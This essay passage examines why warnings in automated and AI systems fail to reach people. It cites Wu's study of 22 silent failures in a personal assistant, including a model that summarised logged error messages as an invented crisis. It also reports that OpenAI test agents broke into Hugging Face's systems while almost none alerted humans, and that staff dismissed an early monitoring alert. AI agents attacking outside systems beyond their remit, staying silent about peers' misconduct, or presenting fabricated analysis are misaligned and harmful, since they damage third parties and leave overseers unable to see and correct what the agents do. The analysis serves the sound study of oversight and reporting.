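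### Warnings that reach nobody who can use them

The runs that Wang and colleagues studied involved no people, so they cannot show what happens when a warning has to reach a person outside the system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent its owner summaries and alerts. In each incident, the system failed for a time while every automated indicator looked healthy. A person reading the output found about 70% of the failures, with complaints such as "this digest looks shallow". The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks, most of which passed throughout.

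The incidents include versions of all the cases except a plain overridden warning. The longest incident was also the closest to the migration. Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because the operating system denied access to the backup job. The diagnostic tools lacked permission too, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded their empty output as normal. Nobody saw the warning, and the omission was made by whoever built tools that could not distinguish an empty result from a refusal.

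In another incident, a logging fault put error messages into the material that a language model was supposed to summarise. Instead of reporting the errors, the model wrote a confident analysis of an invented crisis at a technology company. The system sent this to the owner, who was then misinformed as well as unaware of the errors. The failure to report them is hard to attribute to the model, since nothing in the material marked the messages as errors. Wu fixed the logging so that such messages went elsewhere.

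The other incidents show that a report can arrive and still not be useful. An evening summary failed on two consecutive days because a backup provider's free allowance had run out, but each alert read "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". Three programs in a row had passed the error along and dropped part of the explanation, so the owner received an alert he could not act on. He did not respond usefully, but no standard of care would have required him to guess the cause. The relevant omission was the programs' failure to keep the explanation attached, which any of the three could have done.

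During a nine-hour outage, three alarms failed. One program suppressed messages during quiet hours, including those on the emergency channel. A second logged a warning without alerting anyone, and a third restarted the service and reported success without checking that it worked. Wu then made it a rule that an alarm must not depend on the system it monitors.

Wu also examined 15 of the incidents and found that the checks already in place would have fully caught none of them and given a partial warning in two. For 13 of the 15, the checks Wu wrote afterwards would block at least half of failures of the same kind. In 12 cases the earlier checks missed the fault because nobody had thought to look at that aspect of the system. Any method that finds omissions by comparing a run with a list of required actions has the same problem, because the list contains only what somebody has already thought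 of, whereas a person can notice that a result is odd without a list.

The 70% figure isn't a reliable estimate for other systems, because it comes from one system with an attentive owner, who classified the incidents himself with help from an AI assistant. Wu included only failures that had slipped past the automated checks, which partly explains the tests' low score. The sample also leaves out failures that nobody has discovered yet.

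In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and the research organisation METR published reports on the attack in August. No agent appears to have told a human what was happening. Platformer writes that METR's search found only three to six examples of agents briefly considering doing so, and Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI learning of its agents' role after an alert from a monitoring tool.

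According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI says that a few agents refused to take part and "walked away" from the group. Refusing keeps an agent from doing the harm itself, but the others can carry on, so an agent that only walks away may still have failed to report them. A company that wants reports as well as refusals has to ask for both and give agents somewhere to send the reports.

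Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also alerted people at OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI's report says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The staff saw the alert and made a decision about it, so their case is closer to that of the agent that explained away the zero than to that of the administrator who never replied. Sending the alert to more people might have helped, but a rule set in advance for which alerts stop an evaluation would have addressed the decision itself.
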